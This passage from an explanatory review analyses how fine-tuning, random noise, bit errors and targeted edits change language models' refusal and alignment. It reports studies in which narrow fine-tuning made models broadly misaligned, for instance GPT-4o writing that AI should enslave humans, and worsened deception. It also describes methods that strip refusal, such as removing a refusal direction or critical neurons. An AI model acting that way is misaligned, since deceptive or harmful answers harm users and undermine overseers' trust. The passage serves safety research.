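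Being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes a change dangerous, because nearly all random directions are also almost perpendicular to it, and most of them are safe at moderate distances. Yang and colleagues found that the overlap with the alignment direction averaged 0.0006 for harmful training and 0.0085 for random changes, so both were close to perpendicular. The danger must come from particular perpendicular directions. Moving far enough back along the alignment direction is also dangerous, because it eventually produces the base model, which has had no safety training.

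The team used the idea to design a training method that penalizes the part of each update perpendicular to the alignment direction. When they trained Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, the method reduced unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy on the intended task at 84.3%. But if nearly all of an update is perpendicular, the penalty restrains nearly all of it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the weights close to where they started, regardless of direction.

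### Why gradients favor sensitive directions

A gradient step has a structure that noise lacks. Suppose that a weight matrix *W* receives an activation *x* while the model processes one token of a training text. The slope of the loss with respect to the matrix's output is a list of numbers, δ. The slope with respect to the weights is then δ*x*ᵀ, a rank-one matrix, and a training step of size η changes the weights by −ηδ*x*ᵀ. If a different text produces the activation *x*′ at the same place, its output changes by

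−ηδ(*x*ᵀ*x*′)

The output for the new text therefore moves along the same direction, δ, by an amount that depends on how much *x* and *x*′ have in common. Activations for unrelated texts can have a lot in common, so a step that improves the answer to one request can shift the answers to many others.

If a matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and *x* and *x*′ have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the step shifts the output for the new text about 32 times as far as random noise of the same total size would. Along δ, the step's effect is about 2,000 times that of the noise, because noise spreads its effect over all 4,096 output directions. If refusal is sensitive to movement along δ, harmless training can damage it with a weight change so small that random noise of the same size would do nothing.

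Some evidence suggests that real training works this way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on narrow datasets. The activation shifts for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts had moderate to high overlap.

Training steps can also move the weights farther than random steps of the same length. If 400 steps all point the same way, the weights move 400 step lengths, whereas 400 random steps move them only about √400, or 20. Real gradients fall between these extremes because gradients from different examples point the same way along some directions and oppose each other along others.

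This explains why training might move the weights in a sensitive direction, but not why it usually weakens refusal instead of strengthening it. One reason must be that well-trained models can't refuse much more than they already do. The data's content probably matters too. Nearly every example in a set like Alpaca is a request followed by an answer, so many training steps push the model toward answering, even though nobody chose the examples for that purpose.

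Some harmless examples do much more damage than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated the length of the gradient for each example in Dolly, then fine-tuned models on different selections of 3,000 examples. The table shows the harmful compliance rate on AdvBench.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
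| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients of middling length | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were often tasks with very short answers, such as sorting a text into a category. A chat model tends to write at length, so a one-word target requires a large correction. Learning to be brief has no obvious connection to safety, yet fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen's compliance by 16.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points for examples with mid-sized gradients.

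One possible explanation is that longer gradients move the weights further. Bach and colleagues argue against this because limiting gradient length during training didn't solve the problem. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because AdamW already cancels much of the difference in gradient length. But this also means longer gradients shouldn't produce much longer steps, so it is more likely that direction matters.

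The team suspects that these examples undo the changes made by alignment training and return the model toward its earlier, pretrained state. The models' outputs are consistent with this, since they were closer to the pretrained model's after training on the examples with the longest gradients than after training on those with middling ones. The evidence from the weights is weaker. The team measured how far the gradients pointed back toward the pretrained model, using only the 1,000 weights in each component that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the overlap was 0.119 for the longest gradients and 0.104 for middling ones. In one part of Llama's last layer, it was 0.104 and 0.102, and the middle layers of both models showed no clear difference.

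If fine-tuning mostly shifts the model along a few directions that refusal depends on, the rest of the refusal mechanism might survive. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that it does survive. They fine-tuned six models and found that losses before and after training correlated at 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful examples, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary examples.

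A high correlation doesn't show that refusal survived. If training lowered the loss on every harmful answer by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, but the model might now give those answers. The team's repair is better evidence. It changes the weights to make harmful answers less probable while limiting any increase in the loss on ordinary examples. In three fine-tuned models, it reduced the rate of harmful replies on AdvBench to 3.0% or less. A chosen change to the weights can therefore reverse much of the accidental damage from ordinary training.

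### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, up from zero. For example, it wrote that AI systems should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

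The controls suggest that the direction of the change matters much more than its size. Neither training on secure code nor training on the same insecure code had a similar effect when, in the insecure case, the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. With that request, the code no longer implied an assistant that was harming its user.

This effect differs from the loss of refusal. The models trained on insecure code mostly continued to refuse harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehavior. Fine-tuning can therefore damage either behavior and leave the other mostly intact.

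A very simple change can cause broad misbehavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. An adapter is a small trainable add-on to a model's fixed weights. A rank-one adapter consists of one column and one row of numbers, whose product changes a weight matrix. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, training adjusts only 10,240 numbers, but their product can change all 26 million entries.

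Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 14B with a rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice. The change wasn't necessarily small, because rank measures the number of directions in a change, not its length, and their setup multiplied the product of the adapter's two matrices by 256. Training also selected the adapter's direction, so the result doesn't show how often a random rank-one change of the same length would have the same effect.

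The effect seemed easy to reverse, but largely because the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. After about 40 examples of good financial advice, the model behaved well again and seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. When the team matched the lengths of the answers, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round could misalign the model again. This is a reason for caution about other claims that a little good data can repair a model.

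A small set of directions in the activations may explain why narrow training has broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training in four unrelated domains used the same few directions, which existed before fine-tuning and seem to represent a kind of character. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any training, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

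Removing the same directions from the gradients, and so from the weight updates, made no difference, and misalignment still reached 26.6%. As with freezing safety weights, training evidently produced other weight changes that led to the same behavior. Many different weight changes can move the activations in the same direction, so alignment beyond refusal may be a small target when measured by directions in the activations but a much larger one when measured by weight changes.

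It's less clear why a model would learn a narrow task through a broad change of character. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organization FAR.AI, suggests that training algorithms favor simple solutions, and that becoming a generally bad assistant may be simpler than learning to be bad only at code. If so, adapters could make the problem worse, since they limit training to simple changes. Misalignment also appears in models trained without such limits, but that would not refute this hypothesis.

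Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, took the average difference between the activations of Qwen3.5-27B before and after training on insecure code, then added it to the original model's activations. The model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested. They describe this as emergent misalignment, but they tested the model with harmful requests, which mainly measure refusal. Adding random vectors can also weaken refusal, so only a comparison with random vectors of the same length could show how much the insecure code contributed.

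The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior, they calculated the rise as a share of the largest rise possible:

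shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 50% to 70% is a shift of 0.4. The average shift over all datasets and behaviors ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of Ministral's shift may come from general damage to the model, because its average score on tests of ability fell 6.7 percentage points.

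Qwen3.8's near-perfect resistance may have little to do with alignment. In 48 of its 64 layers, the adapters did not change the parts that carry information between tokens, so training may have affected this model less than the others. If so, a different form of fine-tuning could give a much worse result.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings, and the average shift was close to zero. This is strong evidence that moving the weights through fine-tuning doesn't usually cause broad misbehavior by itself. The result is more reassuring than what Qi and colleagues found for refusal, but the good answers came from datasets designed as controls, and developers' own data may be less carefully chosen.

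Fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehave in different ways, which would be unexpected if all misalignment came from one direction. The team compared pairs of models that gave misaligned answers at identical rates on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. Gemma 4 31B had an average shift of only 0.079 but a shift of 0.425 in deception. A shared direction can explain why several behaviors often worsen together, but deception, at least, seems to present a separate target.

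## How often a random change improves a model

Most of the experiments so far have measured the harm that weight changes do. A trait's mutational target also includes the mutations that improve it, and random changes to a language model sometimes raise its scores. On mathematics tests, more than half of small random changes leave a large model scoring at least as well as before, though chance variation in the scores accounts for part of this. Safety scores are harder to interpret, because a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has almost no room to improve.

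### Counting improvements in Qwen2.5

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added bell-curve noise to every weight of Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, or about 5% of a typical weight of 0.02. They defined the density of solutions as

δ(*m*) = chance that the noisy model's score is at least the original score + *m*

When *m* is zero, a tie counts as a success. Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies of each model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. The share of copies that improved by at least 5% also grew with model size.

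In the density measurements, the models chose their words with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would score slightly differently each time. A change with no effect would therefore match or beat a typical original score about half the time. Compared with that 50% baseline, 60% and 64% are only modest evidence of real improvement, while the 0% means nearly every random change made the smallest model worse.

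Much of the rise could therefore come from larger models tolerating noise better, which would raise the share from near zero to about half without any real gains. Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model had no clear basin and the largest had the widest one.

Some of the improvement is also superficial. Gan and Isola selected the 50 best noisy copies of the 3-billion-weight model and had them vote on each answer, which raised accuracy on GSM8K to 86.7%. On 12.3% of the 1,319 test questions, the group solved a problem that the original model had got wrong. On another 19.0%, the original model had solved the problem but written its answer in a format that the automatic checker rejected.

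### Gains on one task and losses on another

Gan and Isola also scored 500 random changes on seven tasks, including programming, story writing and chemistry. They ranked the changes on each task and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The resulting value is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose steadily with model size, and they conclude that most of the useful changes help one task and hurt others.

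Unrelated rankings are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. If the rankings are unrelated, a change that helps with mathematics is no more or less likely than any other change to help with chemistry. Luck in scoring would also make the rankings look unrelated, especially in large models, where small random changes to the weights have little real effect.

There is still good reason to expect trade-offs. Pretraining lowers a model's total loss over many kinds of text. Where that total is lowest, the slopes for the different kinds cancel, so any small change that lowers the loss on one kind raises the combined loss on the rest by the same amount. Further training moves a chat model's weights away from that point, but they usually stay close to it. Gan and Isola argue similarly, calling the pretrained model a jack of all trades.

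Ji, Wan and colleagues measured how often one random change improves a model's performance on two tasks at once in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026). For each pair of tasks, they chose the best of 5,000 random changes by its scores on both, then tested it on new questions. In five models with at least 1.5 billion weights, the chosen change improved performance on both tasks in 49.7% of trials and worsened it on at least one in 35.4%. The success rate was 21.9% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 61.0% in the 7-billion-weight one.

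When the team instead averaged the best change for each task, both tasks improved in only 26.9% of trials, close to the 25% expected if each task had an independent, even chance of improving. Pleiotropy limits gains as well as losses because, as Ji and colleagues point out, the harm that one change does to the other's task can outweigh the benefit, even if the two changes are perpendicular and don't interact.

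### How wide a region produces a behavior

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) took a more detailed measurement on 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. For each of nine behaviors, such as answering in French, they used training to find a fixed shift to apply to the activations at every layer.

They then tested the push at combinations of seven lengths and nine angles of rotation from its trained direction. The size of a behavior's region is the share of these combinations that kept at least half of the trained push's effect. For a typical behavior, at least half of the effect remained at lengths between 0.61 and 1.86 times the original and at rotations of up to 50°. Further training can enlarge these regions. By a related measure, the typical region size in OLMo-2 7B grew from 0.40 in the base model to 0.79 in the finished chat model.

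This comes close to measuring target size directly, because it gives the share of a defined set of changes that produce a behavior. But the set is centered on a push that training had already found. In Qwen2.5 7B, the push has 3,584 numbers per layer, so a random direction typically overlaps the trained one by 1/√3,584, or 1.7%. A direction within 50° overlaps it by at least 64%, and a random draw will essentially never come that close. The width of the region therefore shows how precisely someone has to aim a change, not how often a random change succeeds.

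Gröger and colleagues drew 300 random changes to each model's weights at each of several noise sizes. They kept the 20 changes that scored best on 32 test items and tested them again on 64 new items. A change counted as a success if it raised the score on the new items by at least 0.10 and the model still wrote fluently.

On GSM8K, they found successes in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the 20 finalists succeeded, which is about 4 of the 300 changes drawn, or 1.3%. Some of the 280 discarded changes might also have succeeded. The rate is far below Gan and Isola's 64% for the largest Qwen2.5 model, partly because a success here required a gain of ten percentage points, whereas Gan and Isola also counted ties.

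The table shows the results for the nine behaviors. The trained push's score is the gain over the original model for the first four behaviors and the share of exactly correct answers for the last five.

| Behavior | Score with the trained push | Models with a successful random change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0 of 18 |
| Answer as a pirate | 0.29 | 0 of 18 |
| Answer as a grumpy critic | 0.19 | 0 of 18 |
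| Answer in bullet points | 0.89 | 4 of 18 |
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 3 of 18 |
| Return the last word | 0.85 | 0 of 18 |
| Echo the input if a condition holds | 0.78 | 5 of 18 |
| Replace the first letter by a cipher | 0.80 | 0 of 18 |
| Look up a word in a memorized table | 0.86 | 0 of 18 |

No random change produced French, the pirate or the grumpy critic, the three behaviors with the narrowest regions. Random changes also failed to produce three other behaviors. Gröger and colleagues take the failures on the narrowest three as a sign that random changes succeed by landing in wide regions. But if width made no difference, those three would still all be among the six failures about 24% of the time.

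The cutoff of 0.10 was also harder to reach for those three behaviors. It is more than half of the gain from training for the grumpy critic, but only about a tenth of the gain for copying.

The comparison across individual models is stronger evidence. When the team sorted all 162 combinations of model and behavior by region width, random changes succeeded in none of the narrowest quarter and in 17% of the widest quarter. Width seems to matter, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even if all 300 random changes to a model fail, the true success rate for that model could still be as high as about 1%.

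None of the nine behaviors is a safety behavior. The team trained models to be sycophantic elsewhere in the paper, but did not include sycophancy in the random search. It is not known whether the region for refusal is wide like the one for bullet points or narrow like the one for French.

### Whether the gains come from the weights

Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of experts, which are nearby sets of weights that are each good at some task. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the gains from selecting 50 noisy copies of a model and combining their answers by vote, but argues that nearby experts aren't needed to explain those gains.

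They first added noise to a single layer of OLMo-3 7B, which recovered much of the gain on Countdown. Then they left the weights alone and added a fixed random number to the model's score for each token in its vocabulary. One copy might slightly prefer the word "so", and another the word "then". They selected and combined these copies as before. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with noise in their weights. In a larger comparison using Gan and Isola's own code, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three.

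Adding fixed numbers to the output is equivalent to changing a bias in the last layer, so these copies are also random weight changes of a restricted kind. The experiment casts doubt on the idea that noise finds new abilities deep in the network. Dufour and colleagues approximated the effect of full weight noise as a simple shift in token scores, and this correctly predicted 89.7% of the tokens that the noise changed. Small noise seems to act mostly by changing which token the model picks when the top scores are close.

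Voting among varied answers can raise accuracy even when no copy is better than the original. With its weights unchanged, OLMo-3 reached 77.7% on MATH-500 when it answered each question 50 times with some randomness and the most common answer was taken as final. The gains from voting are therefore poor evidence of how often a random change improves a model.

The scores of single copies are more relevant, but selection inflates them. On Countdown, the best noisy copy of OLMo-3 gained 11 points on the 200 questions used to choose it but only 2.4 on new ones. In a smaller test with new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, unselected copies averaged 69.4%, and the original scored 67.7%. Selection barely helped, and the average random change did about as well as the original or slightly better.

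Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the original weights. Their language experiments stop at models with 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion. The reexamination also doesn't refute Gan and Isola's density figures, which involve no voting or selection, but it makes it more likely that many of the counted improvements are small shifts in wording or format.

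### The ceiling in safety scores

Random changes can improve a score only if the score has room to rise. Gan and Isola illustrate this with a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, some random changes made it better at continuing straight lines. When they trained it only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect and no random change helped.

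A well-trained chat model is in a similar position on a test of blunt harmful requests. Suppose it refuses 99% of them, and its tendency to refuse varies across requests along a bell curve. Suppose also that random changes shift this curve by half a standard deviation, up as often as down. An upward shift raises the refusal rate to 99.8%, a gain of 0.8 points, while a downward shift lowers it to 96.6%, a loss of 2.4 points. With shifts of a full standard deviation, the gain is still under one point, but the loss is more than eight.

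The average measured effect is therefore a loss, even though the underlying changes are balanced. At a refusal rate of 50%, the same shifts would produce equal gains and losses. So an average loss on safety tests can't by itself show that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones, whether the target is large or small.

The ceiling also inflates counts of improvement that include ties. Chen and colleagues estimated that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5 7B's refusal score exactly unchanged at one noise level. Gan and Isola's definition with *m* set to zero would then give refusal a density of solutions above 90%, even if no change had made the model safer.

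Searches of recent papers found no direct measurement of this ceiling in safety scores. The closest parallel is *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026), which compares random and guided searches for one good change. Guided search gained most where random changes had already found large improvements over the original model, a gap the paper calls headroom. Where there was little headroom, searching harder mostly picked changes that scored well by chance on the questions used for selection. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, the best of 1,000 random changes raised the score on those questions from 58.0% to 63.3% but lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 test questions from 41.0% to 39.8%.

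A model can have little headroom in this sense and still be far from a perfect score, since that model got most of the test questions wrong. A lack of improvement can mean that no better weights are nearby or that the test can't detect them. If a model refuses every request on a test, the test certainly can't detect better weights, and whether any are nearby remains unknown.

The same searches found no count of how often random changes make a model safer. Rank-one safety injection did make a model safer, and deleting weights with low refusal scores slightly improved one model's resistance to attack, but neither change was random. The closest thing to a count is Kaya's control for rounding errors, in which three of the six random errors lowered Llama 3.2 3B's compliance and three raised it. With only six draws, the true share of changes that lower compliance could be anywhere from about 12%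 to 88%.

A useful count would require testing hundreds of random changes on harmful requests that the original model refuses about half the time, along with the usual checks on harmless requests and general ability.

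## How target size shapes the spectrum of alignment effects

A full description of how random changes affect a model's safety would include both how many make it more or less safe and how large their effects are. Geneticists record both for mutations in a distribution of fitness effects, where fitness means success in surviving and reproducing. *The distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a study of a green alga, defines the distribution as the frequencies of mutations with effects of different sizes. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, the prevailing view is that most mutations are neutral or harmful and few are beneficial, though the exact shape of the distribution has been hard to establish.

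The equivalent for a language model is the spectrum of alignment effects, which is the distribution of gains and losses in aligned behavior across many changes of one kind. Target size is the share of those changes whose effect lies beyond some cutoff. Two models can have the same average loss but very different spectra. For example, nearly every change might lower one model's refusal rate by a tenth of a percentage point, while in the other model one change in a thousand might remove refusal completely and the rest do nothing.

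The shape also depends on how a system's parts interact. *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks* compares simulated organisms whose genes have additive effects with organisms whose genes form a small network. In both, most mutations had little effect. But in the network, a second cluster of mutations lowered fitness by about 11%.

### How many weights a change alters

A simple model, which is this reference's own calculation and doesn't come from a published study, links target size to the chance of harm. Suppose that altering any one of a share *t* of the weights would weaken refusal, and that a random change alters *k* separate weights. The chance that it misses the target is

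(1 − *t*)^*k*

If the target is 3% of the weights, the chance that random changes miss it is 97% when one weight changes, 74% when ten change and about 5% when 100 change. If the target is a thousand times smaller, the chance falls to 5% when 100,000 weights change. Noise, rounding and ordinary fine-tuning can alter billions of weights, so they would almost certainly hit either target. A small target therefore protects a model only against changes to relatively few weights, such as memory errors.

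The 3% figure is only an illustration. Wei and colleagues disabled refusal by removing about that share of the weights together, and losing any one of them would probably do nothing. If refusal fails only after many altered weights fall in the target, random damage causes failure over a narrower relative range. With a 3% target and failure at the first hit, the chance of failure rises from 10% at three or four altered weights to 90% at about 76, a 22-fold increase in altered weights. If failure takes 100 hits, the same rise happens between about 2,900 and 3,800 altered weights, a 1.3-fold increase.

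The small model OPT-125M seems closer to the single-hit case, since flipping any one of certain bits could break it. If it has 180 such bits among 680 million, about 2.6 million random bit flips would give an even chance of breaking it.

### Random and chosen changes of equal length

A change that alters every weight is certain to hit the target, so its effect depends on how far it moves the network in a harmful direction. A random change moves the network very little along any one direction. In a network with *n* weights, a change of the same length aimed along a sensitive direction moves the network about √*n* times as far that way, or about 84,000 times as far for 7 billion weights.

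Chen and colleagues measured distances in Qwen2.5 7B that are consistent with such a gap. Training on harmful requests moved the weights a total distance of 0.071. Random noise that moved them about 251, by the smallest of their estimates, left refusal nearly intact. If the harmful training was enough to end refusal, as their description suggests, it did more damage than random noise about 3,500 times as large.

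The chat model is also close to its base version, at a distance of about 26. All the training that turned the base version into a chat model moved the weights only about a tenth as far as this noise. Exactly reversing the training would undo whatever refusal it had taught, yet a random change ten times as long does almost nothing.

These distances also put a rough limit on how many directions can be as sensitive as the one that harmful training took. Suppose refusal fails once the network's total movement within a set of *k* equally sensitive directions exceeds 0.071. Noise of length 251 moves the network by about 251 × √(*k*/*n*) within that set, where *n* is the total number of directions, 7 billion. For refusal to survive the noise, *k* can be at most about 560. This limit assumes that damage from different directions adds up in this way, and there could be many more directions with weaker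 effects.

### What the edge of a basin implies

The number of sensitive directions should also affect how abruptly refusal fails as noise grows. If only one direction matters, some random draws will move the network far along it and end refusal at low noise, while others will hardly move the network along it and end refusal only at much higher noise. The share of draws that end refusal will therefore rise gradually. If refusal depends on the total movement in many directions, the differences average out and nearly all draws end refusal at about the same noise level.

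The table shows how narrow this transition would be. It assumes that movement either way along a direction does equal harm.

| Sensitive directions | Noise at which 90% of draws fail ÷ noise at which 10% fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 |

Some evidence suggests that many directions matter rather than one. Peng and colleagues tested eight random directions in Llama 2 7B and found that the average safety score over three was close to the average over all eight. However, their score depends little on the width of the basin, which would vary if a single direction mattered. Chen and colleagues also write that different random directions gave nearly identical results, though they plotted only one direction for each basin.

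The sharp edges in the published curves are weaker evidence than they seem. Each curve shows the effect of adding more noise along one random direction. If all the test requests fail at about the same distance along it, the edge will be sharp even if only one direction matters. A better test is to compare the distance to the edge across different random directions, and between each direction and its exact reverse.

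The little evidence on this second point favors fewer directions. Llama 2 wrote the virus tutorial at an α of −0.25 and refused at +0.25, which shouldn't happen if only the total amount of movement matters. That result covers one request and one direction, but other experiments also found large differences between random draws. Kaya's six random versions of a rounding error changed compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 points, and some of the random pushes that Korznikov and colleagues tested were much more harmful than others.

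The basin in Qwen2.5 7B also has a gradual edge by one measure. At one noise level, at least 90% of random directions left the refusal score exactly unchanged, and at twice that level, at least 65% did. If the true shares are close to these lower limits, the decline is too slow for the score to depend on many sensitive directions. The model behind the table predicts that doubling the noise would reduce a 90% share to 59% with one sensitive direction and to 5% with ten.

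Both patterns could be real, because they may describe different requests. The score changes as soon as one answer flips, so its first change reflects the least secure refusals, which may each depend on a few directions. The later collapse of nearly all refusals may involve many more directions.

That collapse may also have little to do with refusal. Enough noise damages every layer, and the errors can build up until the whole model fails, which would give nearly all draws the same sharp edge. The newer Llama and Qwen models fit this explanation, since their refusal withstood about as much noise as their general knowledge. Llama 2 and the Mistral model fit it less well. Llama 2 still wrote fluently after its refusal failed, and the Mistral model lost refusal well before general knowledge. Chen and colleagues add that easier tasks tend to have wider basins. Refusing a blunt request is probably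 easy for these models, so a wide basin may partly reflect the choice of test.

General breakdown is easiest to rule out at noise levels that leave the model's ordinary abilities intact. If compliance still varied widely across hundreds of random noise draws at such a level, that would be good evidence that a few directions matter.

### A different spectrum for each kind of change

The effects of bit errors should form a tall spike at zero with a thin tail of severe losses, because only about one flip in 16 makes a weight very large and nearly all the rest should do almost nothing. This resembles the two clusters in the gene-network simulation, although here the gap comes mainly from how computers store numbers. The type of severe loss depends on the model. In the simulated memory errors described earlier, Llama 3.2 1B was more likely to stop working than to become noticeably less safe, while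 the reverse was true of Gemma 3 1B.

Small dense noise should produce a narrow cluster of effects around zero, with gains about as common as declines, because reversing a small change roughly reverses its effect. With larger noise, the curvature of the loss matters more. Near a well-trained set of weights, moving far enough in either direction usually does harm, so the cluster should shift toward declines until nearly every draw fails.

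Random changes can make a model safer where the original is weak. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from one Vicuna model, copies with slight noise added to their weights resisted harmful requests better than the original did. Slight noise also made Llama 2 less vulnerable to adversarial prompts, though only four of the prompts they tried had worked on the unmodified model. Part of the Llama 2 gain is probably a selection effect. The prompts were chosen because they worked on the original weights, so almost any change to those weights would tend to make them less effective.

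The spectrum for fine-tuning should be broader, and its center should depend on the training data. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples for an ordinary task, it gave unsafe replies to 2.4% of harmful requests. The rate was 16.4% when 5% of the examples were harmful and 46.8% when 20% were. Safe examples can also cancel the effect of harmful ones. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 95.4% of their test requests, but the rate was only 0.2% when they added 100 safe examples to the training data.

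The content of the training examples affects the direction of the weight change as well as its size. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5 7B along two directions, one from training on secure code and one from training on insecure code. The basin for general knowledge was about equally wide along both, but the basin for refusal was much narrower along the insecure direction. They offer this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, but the explanation doesn't fit well, because the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing harmful requests and misbehaved in other ways.

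Targeted edits have no natural spectrum, because their effects depend on what the editor wants. Removing the refusal direction greatly weakens safety behavior, while rank-one safety injection strengthens it. Researchers also tend to publish the edits that worked best, so published edits show what is possible rather than how often an edit succeeds.

Pooling these kinds of change would give a misleading average. Suppose a pool of 1,000 changes contains 979 bit errors that do nothing, 20 fine-tuning runs that each lower the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and one deliberate edit that lowers it by 90. The average loss is 0.29 points, which is close to the effect of the bit errors and far from the effects of the other changes. If the pool instead contained ten deliberate edits and 970 bit errors, the average would be 1.1 points, even though the model was no more fragile. Geneticists have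 a similar reason to separate kinds of mutation, since Plavskin and colleagues found different distributions of effects for two kinds of spontaneous mutation in the same yeast.

### Training refusal to depend on more neurons

Developers may be able to change a model's spectrum by making refusal depend less on a small set of neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried this with Addition by Subtraction, their training method described earlier. The method switches off a model's critical neurons in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to keep refusing. It then switches all the neurons back on.

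The table shows how the models responded to attacks before and after this training. The middle two columns give a judge's scores, from 0 to 1, for how much usable harmful content the replies contained. The last column gives average compliance over ten kinds of disguised request.

| Model | Critical neurons removed | Refusal direction removed | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
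| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

When the team removed three times as many critical neurons from the retrained models, the neuron-removal scores rose only to 0.25 to 0.39. General ability held up fairly well, and MMLU accuracy changed by −3.2 to +0.7 percentage points. The models refused at most 4 of 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous, though their training had included other questions from the same collection.

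Some of the gain came from the extra safety training. In Gemma, the same training with no neurons switched off lowered the neuron-removal score from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the critical neurons at once lowered it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually lowered it to 0.23. The choice of neurons and the gradual schedule both seem to matter, although the team ran these controls on only one model.

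It is less clear that refusal is now spread over more neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not measure this directly, and they use "denser" to mean that refusal depends less on the original set of neurons. The training could also have made refusal stronger everywhere, which would help explain why disguised requests became less effective. Or the new critical neurons could be harder to find with the same search methods.

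Because the team restored the original neurons, the models may instead have gained a backup. A backup would make the target smaller, while spreading refusal across more neurons would make it larger. If either of two separate mechanisms is enough for refusal, and a random change has a 3% chance of disabling each one, it has only a 0.09% chance of disabling both. If refusal instead depends a little on each of many neurons, more changes will affect it, but each will matter less.

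### Rare large losses and common small ones

Suppose a refusal signal is spread equally across *m* of a network's million weights. If a random change deletes 10,000 weights, or 1% of the network, each contributing weight has a 1% chance of being deleted. The average loss is therefore 1% of the signal whatever *m* is, but the distribution of losses around that average depends strongly on *m*.

| Weights sharing the signal | Chance of any loss | Average loss when there is one | Chance of losing at least half |
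|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | about 1 in 40 million |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6% | essentially zero |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.0% | essentially zero |

Spreading the signal over more weights replaces rare, large losses with common, small ones. This clearly helps with a blunt request that the model refuses by a wide margin, because losing 1% of the signal won't change the answer. For a borderline request, it could make things worse. With one critical weight, 99% of deletions don't change the answer, but with 10,000 contributing weights, nearly every deletion weakens the signal slightly, which may be enough to flip the answer.

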